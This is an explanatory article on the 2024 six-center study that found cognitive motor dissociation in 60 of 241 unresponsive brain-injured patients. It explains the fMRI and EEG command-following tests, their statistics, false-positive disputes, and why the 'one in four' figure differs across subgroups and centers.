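# The 2024 multicenter study of cognitive motor dissociation and what its one-in-four figure means

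## What is cognitive motor dissociation, and how is it detected?

Cognitive motor dissociation is a condition in which a person with a severe brain injury makes no visible response to spoken commands but shows a response in their brain activity. When a doctor says "squeeze my hand," the patient doesn't visibly move, but their brain activity changes in a pattern that comes and goes with the instruction. Doctors can detect this pattern with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp.

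Researchers have known of such patients since 2006, mostly from small studies at single hospitals. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) reported the condition in 60 of 241 patients, or about one in four, who did not respond to commands at the bedside at six centers. Interpreting that fraction requires knowing which patients were included and what it takes to pass the tests.

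### The diagnoses and the bedside examination

Doctors classify these patients by arousal (whether the patient is awake) and awareness (whether the patient shows any sign of noticing themselves or their surroundings). The table uses the definitions from Bodien and colleagues and from Egawa, Ader and Claassen (2024), *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*.

| Diagnosis | What the examiner sees | Response to commands or intelligible speech |
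|---|---|---|
| Coma | Eyes stay closed; no arousal | No |
| Vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | Eyes open at times; only reflexes such as blinking and startle | No |
| Minimally conscious state minus | Some sign of awareness, such as following an object with the eyes | No |
| Minimally conscious state plus | Signs of awareness that include language, though they come and go | Yes |
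| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | Correct use of common objects, or correct answers to simple yes/no questions | Yes |

Only patients in the top three rows can have cognitive motor dissociation, since the others already respond visibly to commands. Patients in the third row, the minimally conscious state minus, have already shown the examiner some awareness, so a positive scan shows that they understand language, not that they are conscious. Locked-in syndrome is a separate condition in which patients are conscious and think more or less normally, but paralysis prevents them from moving their limbs or speaking.

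The standard examination is the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised (CRS-R). The examiner works through items for hearing, vision, movement, mouth and speech, communication, and arousal, and adds up a score from 0 to 23. The diagnosis depends on particular behaviors rather than the total. For example, two patients in Bodien, Giacino and Edlow (2017), *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following in Traumatic Disorders*, both scored 3, but one was in a vegetative state and the other was in the minimally conscious state minus because of a more purposeful motor response.

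Examinations without a standard scale misclassify up to 40% of chronic patients, according to Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019), in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*. The CRS-R does better, but it can take 45 minutes, and patients fluctuate so much that a single session is weak evidence of their condition. Like every bedside examination, it also requires the patient to move some part of the body, so someone who understands "open your eyes" but cannot do it looks the same as someone who did not understand.

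Some patients who seem unresponsive do move on command, but the movements are too small for clinicians to see. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes a camera system called SeeMe, which detected comatose patients opening their eyes to command 4.1 days before clinicians did. Cameras can't detect a response in patients who produce no movement at all.

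### A test in the scanner

In task-based fMRI and EEG, patients are asked to imagine a movement instead of making it. According to Mass General Brigham's *International Study Detects Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, the patient hears an instruction such as "imagine opening and closing your hand", then a command to stop 15 to 30 seconds later, and the cycle repeats for several minutes. Software then compares the recordings from the "imagine" periods with those from the "stop" periods. Brain signals fluctuate for many reasons, so a single cycle would prove little, but a difference that follows the commands through many cycles is much harder to attribute to chance.

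In the 2017 fMRI study, for example, patients heard instructions over earphones to imagine squeezing their right hand, or to rest, in 24-second blocks. Two runs gave a total of 96 seconds of imagining to compare with 144 seconds of rest. Every six seconds a voice repeated "keep squeezing" or "keep resting". Because patients heard speech in both conditions, hearing a voice could not by itself explain a difference in brain activity.

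The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures a signal in each that rises when local blood carries more oxygen. For every voxel, software calculates a Z score, which is the difference in signal between imagining and resting relative to the expected random variation. The study set its cutoff at 3.1. A voxel with no real response exceeds that about once in a thousand times, but a brain scan contains many thousands of voxels, so some would pass by chance. The researchers therefore also required the voxels to form a cluster large enough that chance alone would produce one no more than 5% of the time.

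Before looking at the data, the researchers chose to examine only the supplementary motor area and the premotor cortex, which help plan movements. If they had searched the whole brain and picked the area with the most impressive activity, they could have found an apparent response in almost anyone. To count as responding, patients also needed the share of the chosen region that became active to be above the bottom 2.5% of the range in healthy volunteers. The calculation was automatic, so nobody who knew a patient's diagnosis had to judge whether an image looked convincing.

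### Two ways to read an EEG

Staff can record EEG at the bedside with a standard set of 21 electrodes, so the patient doesn't have to go to a scanner. They can also repeat the test during the day, which helps when a patient's alertness fluctuates. The centers in the 2024 study analyzed their recordings in one of two ways.

One way is to compare signal power. An EEG is a mixture of rhythms, and power measures how strong the signal is at a given frequency. Imagining a movement changes some of these rhythms. *Across the consciousness continuum* describes recordings from healthy people in which imagining a fist movement weakened the alpha rhythm, at roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second, over the area of the brain that controls the hand. The analyst therefore computes the power at each electrode in each frequency band and checks whether the difference between "imagine" and "stop" periods is larger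 than chance would explain. With 21 electrodes and four frequency bands, there would be 84 checks, and about four would pass a 5% cutoff even if the patient did nothing. A statistical correction makes the cutoff stricter to account for this.

The alternative is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort data into categories. Egawa and colleagues describe the version that Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University uses in intensive care. The commands are "keep opening and closing your right hand" and "stop opening and closing your right hand", then the same for the left hand, so patients try to move rather than just imagine moving. Software cuts ten seconds of EEG for each command into two-second pieces and measures the power of each piece in four frequency bands. Each piece becomes a row of numbers labeled "keep" or "stop". A support vector machine, a common type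 of classifier, then finds the weighting of those numbers that best separates the two labels.

The program has to be tested on data that the analyst has held back, because a flexible enough program can separate the pieces it has already seen even if they are pure noise. It trains on most of the recording, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this with a different part held back each time. A common score is the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that the program ranks a random "keep" piece above a random "stop" piece. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

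The classifier can score noticeably above 0.5 by chance when the recording is short and noisy, so the analyst uses a permutation test to see how high chance scores go. The analyst shuffles the labels at random, retrains and rescores the classifier, and repeats this many times. If the score with the true labels beats, say, 95% of the shuffled scores, the analyst concludes that brain activity after "keep" differs systematically from activity after "stop".

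In *A Feasibility Study of an Improved Procedure for Using EEG*, Mangia, Pirini and colleagues (2014) could tell which of two tasks healthy people were imagining with 82% accuracy on average, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. NEJM Journal Watch reported that in Claassen's 2019 study, the classifier detected a response in 16 of 104 unresponsive patients (15%). But coughs and muscle twitches also show up on an EEG, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center cautioned that analysts can mistake such artifacts for brain activation if the test is poorly designed.

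### Passing and failing

To pass the test, a patient must hear the command, understand the language, remember what to do, be willing to do it, and keep doing it for minutes, until told to stop. This is probably more demanding than squeezing a doctor's hand once. Rohaut and colleagues consider a sustained response to commands the most direct evidence of covert consciousness available, more direct than measures of the resting brain or of its reactions to patterns of sound.

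Because the test has all those requirements, failing it does not prove that a patient is unconscious. A conscious patient may be deaf, may have lost language to the injury (aphasia), or may not know the language of the test. Pain, delirium or sedation can also break concentration, and five of the ten patients in the 2017 study were on sedatives during their scans.

People who are plainly conscious can fail the test too. In the 2017 study, the scan detected imagined hand squeezing in seven of ten healthy volunteers and imagined tennis in nine of ten. Three of the ten patients could follow commands at the bedside; the hand task detected two of them and the tennis task detected none. Five of the ten patients passed one task, and none passed both. These numbers are small, but they show that the choice of task can decide who counts as a responder.

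*Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a case from an earlier fMRI study by Bardin and colleagues. A patient who had failed the test later recovered enough to talk about it, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

### From one patient to a pooled estimate

The first case was a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a traumatic brain injury. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues placed her in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then to imagine walking through her home. The two tasks activated different brain regions, and the patterns resembled those of healthy volunteers.

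In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues tried the same tasks on 54 patients. *What names for covert awareness?* (Schnakers, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) recounts that five responded, two with a diagnosis of vegetative state and three in the minimally conscious state. One of the five also answered yes/no questions about his own life, using one kind of imagery for "yes" and another for "no". The resulting 9% is not a prevalence figure under the modern definition, because only the minimally conscious patients classed as "minus" would count today, and the split between "minus" and "plus" came after the study. Hawkins adds that one of the "vegetative" responders turned out to be minimally conscious when doctors examined the patient more rigorously.

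In a 2015 editorial, Nicholas Schiff, a neurologist at Weill Cornell Medicine, proposed the term "cognitive motor dissociation" for patients who retain a cognitive capacity that their behavior does not reveal. He was writing about a study of a patient who responded only in the scanner. Researchers had found a broken connection between the patient's thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and primary motor cortex.

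Two meta-analyses of small studies, from 2016 and 2020, put the share of responders among patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state at 14 to 17%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 25% reported in 2024, which also includes patients in the minimally conscious state minus.

### What to call it

Schiff's term, "cognitive motor dissociation", is one of many names for the condition. In their 2022 review, Schnakers and colleagues found 25 names in 161 papers, with "cognitive motor dissociation" in 26 papers and "covert awareness" in 25. The group then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts vote in rounds and see a summary of the answers between them. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, report that 96 experts took part in the spring of 2024 and 75 completed both rounds. At the end, 87% agreed with "covert awareness". "Cognitive motor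 dissociation" got 73%, just under the 75% the organizers required, and it also missed their other criteria for consensus.

Critics of Schiff's term said that it could apply equally to locked-in syndrome or motor neuron disease, and that the word "cognitive" may suggest to families that the patient's thinking is intact, which nobody knows. The vote is weaker evidence than the phrase "international consensus" suggests, because the organizers recruited through their own special interest group and its contacts, and the survey linked to their own earlier review. The vote also didn't end the argument. In *Covert consciousness* (2025), Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues prefer that phrase instead, and three of them (Claassen, Brian Edlow and Olivia Gosseries) also co-authored the 2024 study.

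"Cognitive motor dissociation", as the 2024 study defines it, describes a pair of test results: the patient shows no response to commands at the bedside, but a brain recording shows one. "Covert awareness" describes the patient's mind, which has to be inferred from those results. Doctors normally judge what someone is experiencing from behavior, but in these patients behavior is no longer a reliable guide. *Covert Consciousness* (2025), a paper from the Curing Coma Campaign, treats this as the central difficulty in validating the tests. Inferring that a patient is unaware from a negative result is riskier than inferring awareness from a positive one. "No covert awareness" would have been false of the woman who tried and failed the test, even though "no dissociation detected" accurately reports her result.

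Who gets counted also depends on the label. The survey's definition of covert awareness requires that patients be unable to communicate, but not that they fail to follow commands at the bedside, so some patients in the minimally conscious state plus could qualify. Aubinet and colleagues use an even broader definition that includes people whose brains respond in a complex way to a magnetic or electrical pulse, without being given a command. Their "up to 25%" of unresponsive patients therefore covers a different set of findings from the 25% in the 2024 study.

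## What did the 2024 study find, and why did the rate vary so much?

Six research centers in Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States began planning a joint study in 2008, when nobody knew whether the woman who imagined playing tennis was a rare exception. They pooled results from patients they had tested between 2006 and 2023. Each center recruited its own patients and tested them in its own way, so the overall rate partly depends on which patients enrolled at which center.

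### Who was in the study

The central database had records for 478 people. Bodien and colleagues excluded 125, leaving 353 adults: 61 had no CRS-R score, 43 had no task-based fMRI or EEG data, 16 had uninterpretable recordings, and 5 had their bedside and brain tests more than seven days apart. The centers had already excluded anyone with an earlier neurological or psychiatric disease and anyone who couldn't safely have the test, such as a patient with a magnetic metal implant who would need an MRI.

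These 353 people were a convenience sample. Half had a traumatic brain injury. Their median age at injury was about 38, and the median time since injury was about eight months, though a quarter were within 28 days of injury.

Two-thirds of the participants (232) had already taken part in earlier studies, which had asked different questions. The University of Cambridge said the result confirmed much smaller studies, but it is not a fully independent check on that work because so many participants were carried over.

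The median gap between the bedside examination and the brain recording was one day for fMRI and zero days for EEG, and about 70% of patients had both within a day of each other. The gap matters more for the rest, especially in intensive care, where patients can change quickly. Someone who failed the bedside examination on Monday and passed the scan on Saturday would count as having cognitive motor dissociation, even if by Saturday they could have squeezed a doctor's hand when asked.

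The bedside examiners did not know the scan results, and the staff who removed artifacts from the EEGs did not know the bedside diagnoses. When a patient had fMRI or EEG on several days, the researchers used the best performance from the first day. They could not determine how many poorer results this rule left out.

### The definition in numbers

A patient counted as having cognitive motor dissociation if they responded on at least one fMRI or EEG task and scored below a cutoff on four of the six parts of the CRS-R.

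| Part of the CRS-R | Score had to be below | What a patient does to reach that score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 3 | Moves on command, repeatedly |
| Visual | 5 | Picks out an object that the examiner names |
| Oromotor–verbal | 3 | Says an intelligible word |
| Communication | 1 | Gives recognizable yes/no answers, even wrong ones |

All four cutoffs concern language, so a patient who follows a mirror with their eyes or pushes away something painful can still fall below all of them. This is why the group includes patients in the minimally conscious state minus.

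### One in four, by subgroup

Of the 353 participants, 241 showed no response to commands at the bedside, and 60 of those responded on fMRI, EEG or both. That is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 31%. The interval accounts for chance variation in a sample of this size, but not for any bias in how patients entered the study.

The percentages and intervals in this table are arithmetic on the counts that Bodien and colleagues published.

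| Patients with no response to commands at the bedside | Responded on fMRI or EEG | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 60 of 241 | 25% | 20–31% |
| **Tests given** | | | |
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 | 18% | 10–29% |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 | 13% | 8–21% |
| Both | 36 of 79 | 46% | 35–57% |
| **Bedside diagnosis** | | | |
| Coma or vegetative state | 28 of 140 | 20% | 14–27% |
| Minimally conscious state minus | 32 of 101 | 32% | 23–41% |
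| **Cause** | | | |
| Traumatic brain injury | 39 of 108 | 36% | 28–46% |
| Cardiac arrest or other loss of oxygen | 4 of 45 | 9% | 4–21% |
| Hemorrhage or stroke | 9 of 48 | 19% | 10–32% |
| Other | 8 of 40 | 20% | 10–35% |
| **Time since injury** | | | |
| Under 28 days | 12 of 72 | 17% | 10–27% |
| 28 days or more | 48 of 169 | 28% | 22–36% |

The rate was much higher after trauma, at 36%, than after all other causes of injury, at 16% (21 of 133). This may be partly because a blow to the head can cut connections while sparing much of the cortex, whereas a stopped heart deprives the whole brain of oxygen. The patients who responded were also younger when injured, with a median age of 30.5, compared with 45.3 for those who did not.

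These comparisons can't show which characteristic matters, because the researchers looked at each one separately. Trauma patients, for example, tend to be younger than people who have strokes or cardiac arrests, so their higher rate of cognitive motor dissociation could be partly due to age. The study did not include a multivariable analysis, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. With only 60 positive results across six centers, such an analysis could not have separated the effects of many characteristics anyway.

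### "Conscious" and "able to follow a command"

Bodien and colleagues concluded that about one in four participants without an observable response to commands performed a cognitive task on fMRI or EEG. Much of the press coverage turned this into a claim about consciousness. Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious* opened by saying that at least a quarter of people who cannot physically respond to commands "are actually conscious". The New York Times (2024) asked whether patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state might still be aware, and answered that the study "suggests that a quarter of them are".

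Of the 241 patients, 101 were in the minimally conscious state minus, so an examiner had already seen signs of awareness in them. These 101 included 32 of the 60 patients with cognitive motor dissociation (53%). Scientific American reported that none of the 241 could react to any of the standard bedside tests, which is wrong for these 101.

The brain tests contradicted a bedside diagnosis of unconsciousness in the other 28 patients, who made up 20% of the 140 diagnosed as comatose or vegetative. Together with the 101 patients who showed signs of awareness at the bedside, they bring the number with any evidence of awareness to 129 of the 241, or 54%. "A quarter are conscious" therefore understates how many patients in this sample showed such evidence, but it overstates how often the brain tests found awareness that the examiner had missed, which was in 28 of the 241, or 12%.

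Nicholas Schiff, the study's senior author, also gave a single figure for awareness and language processing in an interview with The Hospitalist. He said that when a careful examination finds no responsiveness, thinking that the patient is unaware and not processing language is wrong "at least 1 in 4 times". The study's figure is 25% for language but 20% for awareness, because the 25% includes minimally conscious patients, whom a careful examiner would not have called unaware.

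### Why patients given both tests did so much better

Among patients who had both fMRI and EEG, 46% responded on at least one. Each test probably detects some patients the other misses, which Bodien and colleagues suggest is one reason their overall rate was higher than earlier ones. Daniel Kondziella, a neurologist at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen who was not an author, told Scientific American that the overall rate might have been even higher if everyone had taken both tests.

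The published counts suggest that having a second test, though it surely helps, can't be the whole explanation. If the patients who had both tests were just like the patients who had one, and took the same tests, fMRI should have detected about 18% of them and EEG about 13%. Together, the tests could then detect at most 31%, and only if no patient passed both. That would be 24 or 25 of the 79 patients in the group, but the tests detected 36.

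Even 31% is a high estimate, because some patients would normally pass both tests. If passing one test didn't change a patient's chance of passing the other, the expected rate would be 29%. That assumption is reasonable here because fMRI and EEG agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Luck could have contributed, because these groups are small. The gap between 46% and 29% is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The gap between 46% and the 31% ceiling is 15 points, just within its margin of about 16, so chance could explain it. But the same pattern appears in the 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside. Among them, 31% of those given only fMRI responded, 22% of those given only EEG, and 58% of those given both, which is again more than the two single-test rates combined.

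More likely, the patients, centers or methods also differed. Patients stable enough to have both a scan and an EEG may have been in better condition than those who had only a bedside EEG in intensive care. Centers that offered both tests may also have used more tasks or more sensitive analyses. The published totals don't break the 79 patients down by center, cause or time since injury, so they don't show which of these differences mattered.

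This also limits what we can infer about the patients who had only one test. If the other test had raised their rate to the expected 29%, the study's overall rate would have been about 34%. The overall rate would have reached 46% only if the single-test patients had resembled the 79 who had both tests, and the arithmetic gives reason to doubt that they did.

### From 2% at one center to 45% at another

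The share of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% at one center to 45% at another. Schiff told The Hospitalist that the reason was unclear.

Chance can't explain a spread that wide. The center with the lowest rate, 2%, must have tested at least 41 patients, because one positive result among fewer would round to 3% or more. If the true rate there had been 25%, the center should have found about ten people with the condition. The probability of finding only one is less than one in a thousand, even after adjusting for having picked the lowest of six centers.

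Differences between patients probably explain some of the variation between centers. According to Mass General Brigham, some centers recruited patients in intensive care within days of the injury, while others included people who had been living in nursing facilities or at home for months or years. But no single characteristic in the table explains all of the variation. A center that saw only cardiac arrest patients would expect a rate of about 9%, and one that saw only trauma patients about 36%. A combination of characteristics could widen the gap, for instance if one center mostly tested young trauma patients long after their injuries and another mostly tested older cardiac arrest patients in their first week.

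The tests differed too. Some patients were asked to imagine moving, some to try to move, and others to tell sights or sounds apart. Centers also used different numbers of tasks and EEG electrodes. Mass General Brigham's own account lists the lack of standardization as a limitation, although The New York Times described the tests as a standardized set.

The number of tasks matters because passing any one of them was enough. If a patient understands everything but produces a detectable response only half the time, a center that gives one task has a 50% chance of finding them, and a center that gives three has an 88% chance, assuming the attempts are independent. Extra tasks also make it more likely that random noise will be mistaken for a response, unless the analysis corrects for them.

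Choices in the analysis can matter as much as the task. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* describes a widely cited EEG result that depended on treating trials within the same block as independent. Stretches of EEG recorded seconds apart tend to look alike whatever the patient is doing, so counting them as separate evidence makes a pattern seem more certain than it is. The paper also notes that publications often don't report such choices, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a center with a high rate had more responsive patients or a more lenient test.

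Because rates differed so much between centers, the overall 25% depends on how many patients each center contributed. Cambridge supplied 100 of the 353 participants. Without the center that had a 2% rate, the overall rate would have been roughly 30% or more.

### Whom the 25% describes

The centers that studied intensive care patients enrolled them consecutively, which limited researchers' ability to choose promising cases. Recruitment of chronic patients was less systematic. Mass General Brigham reports that many participants joined because relatives had heard about the study and contacted the researchers. Families who have seen signs of recognition are probably more likely to do so than families who have seen none, which would raise the rate.

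The patients also had to be alive and within reach of a specialist center. Aarti Sarwal, a neurologist at Virginia Commonwealth University who commented on the study for The Hospitalist, called it "a mammoth task in itself" to find people so long after injury whose care had been good enough for them to get this kind of testing. Many people with severe brain injuries die in the first weeks, some after doctors and family withdraw life support. Schiff acknowledged to The New York Times that those who survive for months may be more resilient, which may also have made them more likely to remain aware.

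Survival is one possible reason why the rate was 17% in the first 28 days and 28% later. Another, Schiff told The Hospitalist, is that people with severe brain injuries keep improving, so later testing catches more of them after they have regained the ability to follow a command. Recovery also lowers the later rate, because patients who improve enough to respond visibly leave the group of 241, which removes some of the most able people. The study can't separate these effects because it compared different people at different times. Kondziella told Scientific American that separating them would take repeated assessments of the same people over weeks or months.

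The 25% therefore applies to adults without earlier neurological or psychiatric disease, most of them more than a month past their injury, who reached one of six specialist centers and took the tests that center used. The 17% from the early group is a closer guide for someone who arrived in intensive care last week, and the 9% is closer for someone whose heart stopped, though the 9% is based on four positive results.

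The 25% figure is a poor basis for national totals. Schiff told The New York Times that up to 100,000 patients in the United States might have some level of consciousness despite their injuries. If that number is 25% of a larger total, the total is about 400,000 patients, and the estimate assumes that patients never seen at a research center respond as often as those who were.

It also assumes a similar mix of diagnoses. The University of Cambridge estimates that 1,000 to 8,000 people in the United Kingdom are in the vegetative state and 20,000 to 50,000 are in the minimally conscious state, which is at least 2.5 minimally conscious patients for every vegetative one. The study had 178 minimally conscious participants and 140 who were comatose or vegetative, a ratio of about 1.3. The calculation must also leave out people in the minimally conscious state plus, because the definition of cognitive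 motor dissociation excludes them.

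## Is the true figure higher or lower than one in four?

In the 2024 study, 60 of 241 patients tested positive. That equals the number who could follow commands only if the tests made no mistakes or the false positives and false negatives cancelled out. Sensitivity is the share of people with an ability whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly calls negative. The study gives a rough idea of its tests' sensitivity but no measurement of their specificity, so whether the true figure is higher or lower than one in four depends largely on the assumed rate of false positives.

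### Why the researchers suspect an undercount

Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who visibly followed an examiner's commands. Only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Since the tests missed 62% of these patients, they presumably also missed many who could follow commands mentally but showed no visible response. Even among the 35 most recovered patients, who could use common objects or answer simple questions, only 17 responded on either test.

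Healthy people did much better than the patients. When the centers tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, 70 to 100% of each group responded. Bodien and colleagues point to the demanding tasks, patients' fluctuating alertness, and the strict thresholds that the centers set to avoid false positives.

Some other studies have found higher rates. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* describes a portable device that uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. The device detected a response to commands in 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients (35%) and in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers. Because the sample was only 23 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 55%.

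*Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a 2026 conference abstract by Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, pooled 94 studies and estimated the rate at 31.5% for tests that ask the patient to do something. The rate was lower in studies with stricter criteria and higher in studies with more EEG sessions per patient. Extra sessions can catch a patient at a more alert moment, but they can also add false positives.

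The 38% figure is also a reason to doubt the tests. *Pandora's Box* (2024), a column in a psychiatry journal, said the difference between 25% and 38% was smaller than expected. People who visibly follow commands should pass a test of command-following far more often than people who don't. The gap is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 11, and most of it comes from patients in their first month. Among those tested later, 28% of patients without a bedside response passed, compared with 35% of those with one, and chance could explain that difference.

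The rates in the two minimally conscious groups were even closer, at 32% for "minus" and 34% for "plus". Either most "minus" patients can follow commands but can't show it, or the test results depend on something besides the ability to follow commands.

### Correcting for the tests' mistakes

Positive results come from two sources: people with the ability whom the test detects, and people without it who pass by mistake. Adding the two together and solving for the share of people with the ability gives a standard correction:

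true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table uses the observed 25% and a sensitivity of 38%. It is an illustration, since nobody knows which row is right.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate | False positives among the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 5 |
| 90% | 52% | 11 |
| 80% | 27% | 35 |
| 75% | About zero | All 60 |

If the tests produce few false positives, the true rate is more than double the published one. At 80% specificity, the corrected rate is close to 25%, but only because the missed patients and the false positives happen to balance. More than half of the families who received a positive result would then have received a wrong one.

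The 38% sensitivity estimate comes from only 112 people, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 30 to 48%. With perfect specificity, that range gives a corrected rate between 52 and 83%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are equally sensitive in patients who do and don't respond at the bedside. Sensitivity could be lower in the unresponsive patients, who are generally more severely injured and may find it harder to concentrate for several minutes. It could also be higher, because someone whose main problem is a broken connection to the muscles may think more clearly than someone who occasionally manages to squeeze a hand. If sensitivity were 70%, as in the worst-performing healthy group, the corrected rate would be 36% at perfect specificity and 25% at 90% specificity.

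The estimate also depends on what counts as "ability". A patient who can squeeze a hand when asked but can't imagine playing tennis for minutes at a time counts as a miss in the 38% figure, even though the scan result is correct as a measure of sustained mental effort. The 65% therefore estimates how many patients could follow a simple command if their bodies allowed it, a larger group than those who could sustain a mental task.

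### Nobody measured the false positives

To measure specificity, researchers need people who are known not to be following the commands, and the 2024 study had no such group. Bodien and colleagues argue that a positive result is trustworthy because the tasks demand several complex mental functions for minutes at a time. That makes the test hard for a patient to pass, but the chance that noise will produce a positive result depends on the statistical analysis, not on the difficulty of the task.

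One way to check whether responses come merely from hearing the words is to play the instructions to healthy volunteers and ask them to ignore the instructions. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, a 2012 paper from Damian Cruse's group, reports that earlier studies used this approach. It can't show how well the analysis handles the muscle activity and unstable rhythms in recordings from injured patients.

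Giving patients more than one test makes false positives more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a patient, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.75% with two independent tests (1 − 0.95²) and about 14% with three. Keeping each patient's best result adds to the problem. We don't know how large a correction the study would need, because we don't know how many results were discarded.

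The study's results limit how common false positives could have been. In any group, the share of patients who pass the test should be at least as high as the share of people who pass without following commands. Only 9% of the cardiac arrest patients without a bedside response passed. If the error rate was the same for everyone, specificity was therefore about 91% or better, and the corrected rate would be at least 54%. But there were only 45 cardiac arrest patients, so specificity could have been as low as 79%, which would lower the corrected rate to 22%. The error rate may also have differed between groups, since patients with other injuries may have taken different tests or produced noisier recordings.

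The bedside examination can also be wrong. Pincherle, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Early discrimination of cognitive motor dissociation from disorders of consciousness*, used a checklist of subtle behaviors on 37 patients whom the CRS-R had classified as comatose or vegetative, and found signs of remaining cognition in 26. Most items on the checklist, such as grimacing or pushing away a painful stimulus, don't involve commands, so these 26 patients weren't necessarily following commands that the CRS-R had missed. But the paper also cites advice to do at least five CRS-R examinations within two weeks, whereas the 2024 study required only one.

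If further examinations had shown 40 of the 241 patients following commands, and those 40 had passed the brain tests at the 38% rate, removing them would leave 45 positives among 201 patients, or 22%. The rate of hidden command-following would fall slightly because patients had been reclassified, with no change in how conscious they were.

### The dispute over three patients

A dispute over an earlier EEG study shows how a statistical assumption can make noise look like a positive result. In 2011 Cruse and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 3 of 16 patients in a vegetative state could imagine moving a hand or their toes on command. The patients did the two tasks in separate blocks of trials, and the researchers used a classifier to try to identify from the EEG which movement each patient was imagining.

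Cruse's group gave its data and software to a team that included Nicholas Schiff. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, 2013), the team concluded that the three positive results depended on assumptions that the patients' recordings did not meet.

The original analysis always tested the classifier on a hand block and a toe block that were next to each other in the recording. Muscle tension and alertness drift during a session, so a classifier can learn a difference between neighboring blocks that has nothing to do with the task. When Goldfine and colleagues tested the classifier on blocks further apart, accuracy fell to chance in one of the three patients and below chance in another.

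The other assumption was that the trials were independent, like separate coin tosses. The classifier was right in 61% of one patient's 202 EEG trials, which would be very unlikely if it were guessing and the trials were independent. But trials in the same block resembled one another, so the result was weaker evidence than it looked. The classifier also scored well below chance more often than guessing on independent trials would explain, which is a sign that the trials weren't independent.

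Goldfine and colleagues then used a permutation test that took the blocks into account. One of the three patients still had a significant result (p = 0.0286). After correction for the number of people tested, no patient's result was significant, but those of the healthy volunteers who had passed still were. Goldfine and colleagues also separately compared EEG power during the task and at rest, and found no response in any of the 16 patients.

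The correction made it very hard for the remaining patient to count as responsive. Eight blocks, four for each movement, can be divided into two equal groups in only 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1 in 35, or 0.0286, which is what this patient scored. If the correction covered all 16 patients, its usual formula would have required about ten of them to score that well before any could count. The reanalysis therefore removed the evidence for this patient without showing that the patient had failed to respond. Goldfine and colleagues told *The Lancet*'s reviewers that they were disputing whether the method gave convincing evidence of a signal, not trying to prove that there was none.

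Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2013) published a reply in the same issue. By then the group had developed another procedure, described in the 2012 paper, in which they ask patients to try to move their left or right hand and assess the result with permutation tests. In that paper, the group treats a failed test as entirely inconclusive. On that view, even a perfect reanalysis could remove the evidence that the three patients were aware but couldn't show that they were unaware.

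Several researchers from each side later worked together on the 2024 study, including Schiff and Jonathan Victor from the reanalysis, and Adrian Owen and Steven Laureys from the original team. The paper cites Cruse's 2011 study among those that tested the centers' EEG methods on healthy volunteers. The 2013 reanalysis is a reason not to rely on tests in healthy volunteers alone, since the same statistics had worked in healthy people but failed in patients.

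### Positive results without any commands

Researchers can also look for false positives by analyzing recordings in which nobody gave a command. The Curing Coma Campaign proposed this "ghost response check" in its paper on the limits of these tests. In November 2026, Alon Gorenshtein and a different group of colleagues reported the results of one in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*.

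Researchers rebuilt ten published analyses and applied them to ordinary clinical EEGs from 974 patients, as if commands had been given at the usual times. Then, with the rules fixed, they repeated the test on 730 new patients. Seven of the ten analyses gave positive results in no more than 7% of patients. One of the seven, the classifier from Jan Claassen's 2019 study, did so in 6.9% of the first set and 3.4% of the second. The other three analyses gave positive results in 14 to 23% of the first set and at similar rates in the second.

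A comparison of EEG power that Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011 performed worst, with false positives in 23% of patients. It treated several measurements from the same command as if they were independent, much the same mistake that Goldfine's team later found in Cruse's work. Treating each command as a single unit cut the false-positive rate to 0.8% in new patients. Sensitivity fell only slightly, with the corrected version detecting imagined movement in 93% of recordings from stroke patients, compared with 98% before.

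Cruse's 2011 method gave positive results in about 2% of new recordings, although its own rule implied 0.5%. With a 2% error rate, 3 false positives among 16 patients would be unlikely. But the researchers had chosen the version of each method that gave the fewest positives, and the three disputed patients may have had unusually noisy recordings.

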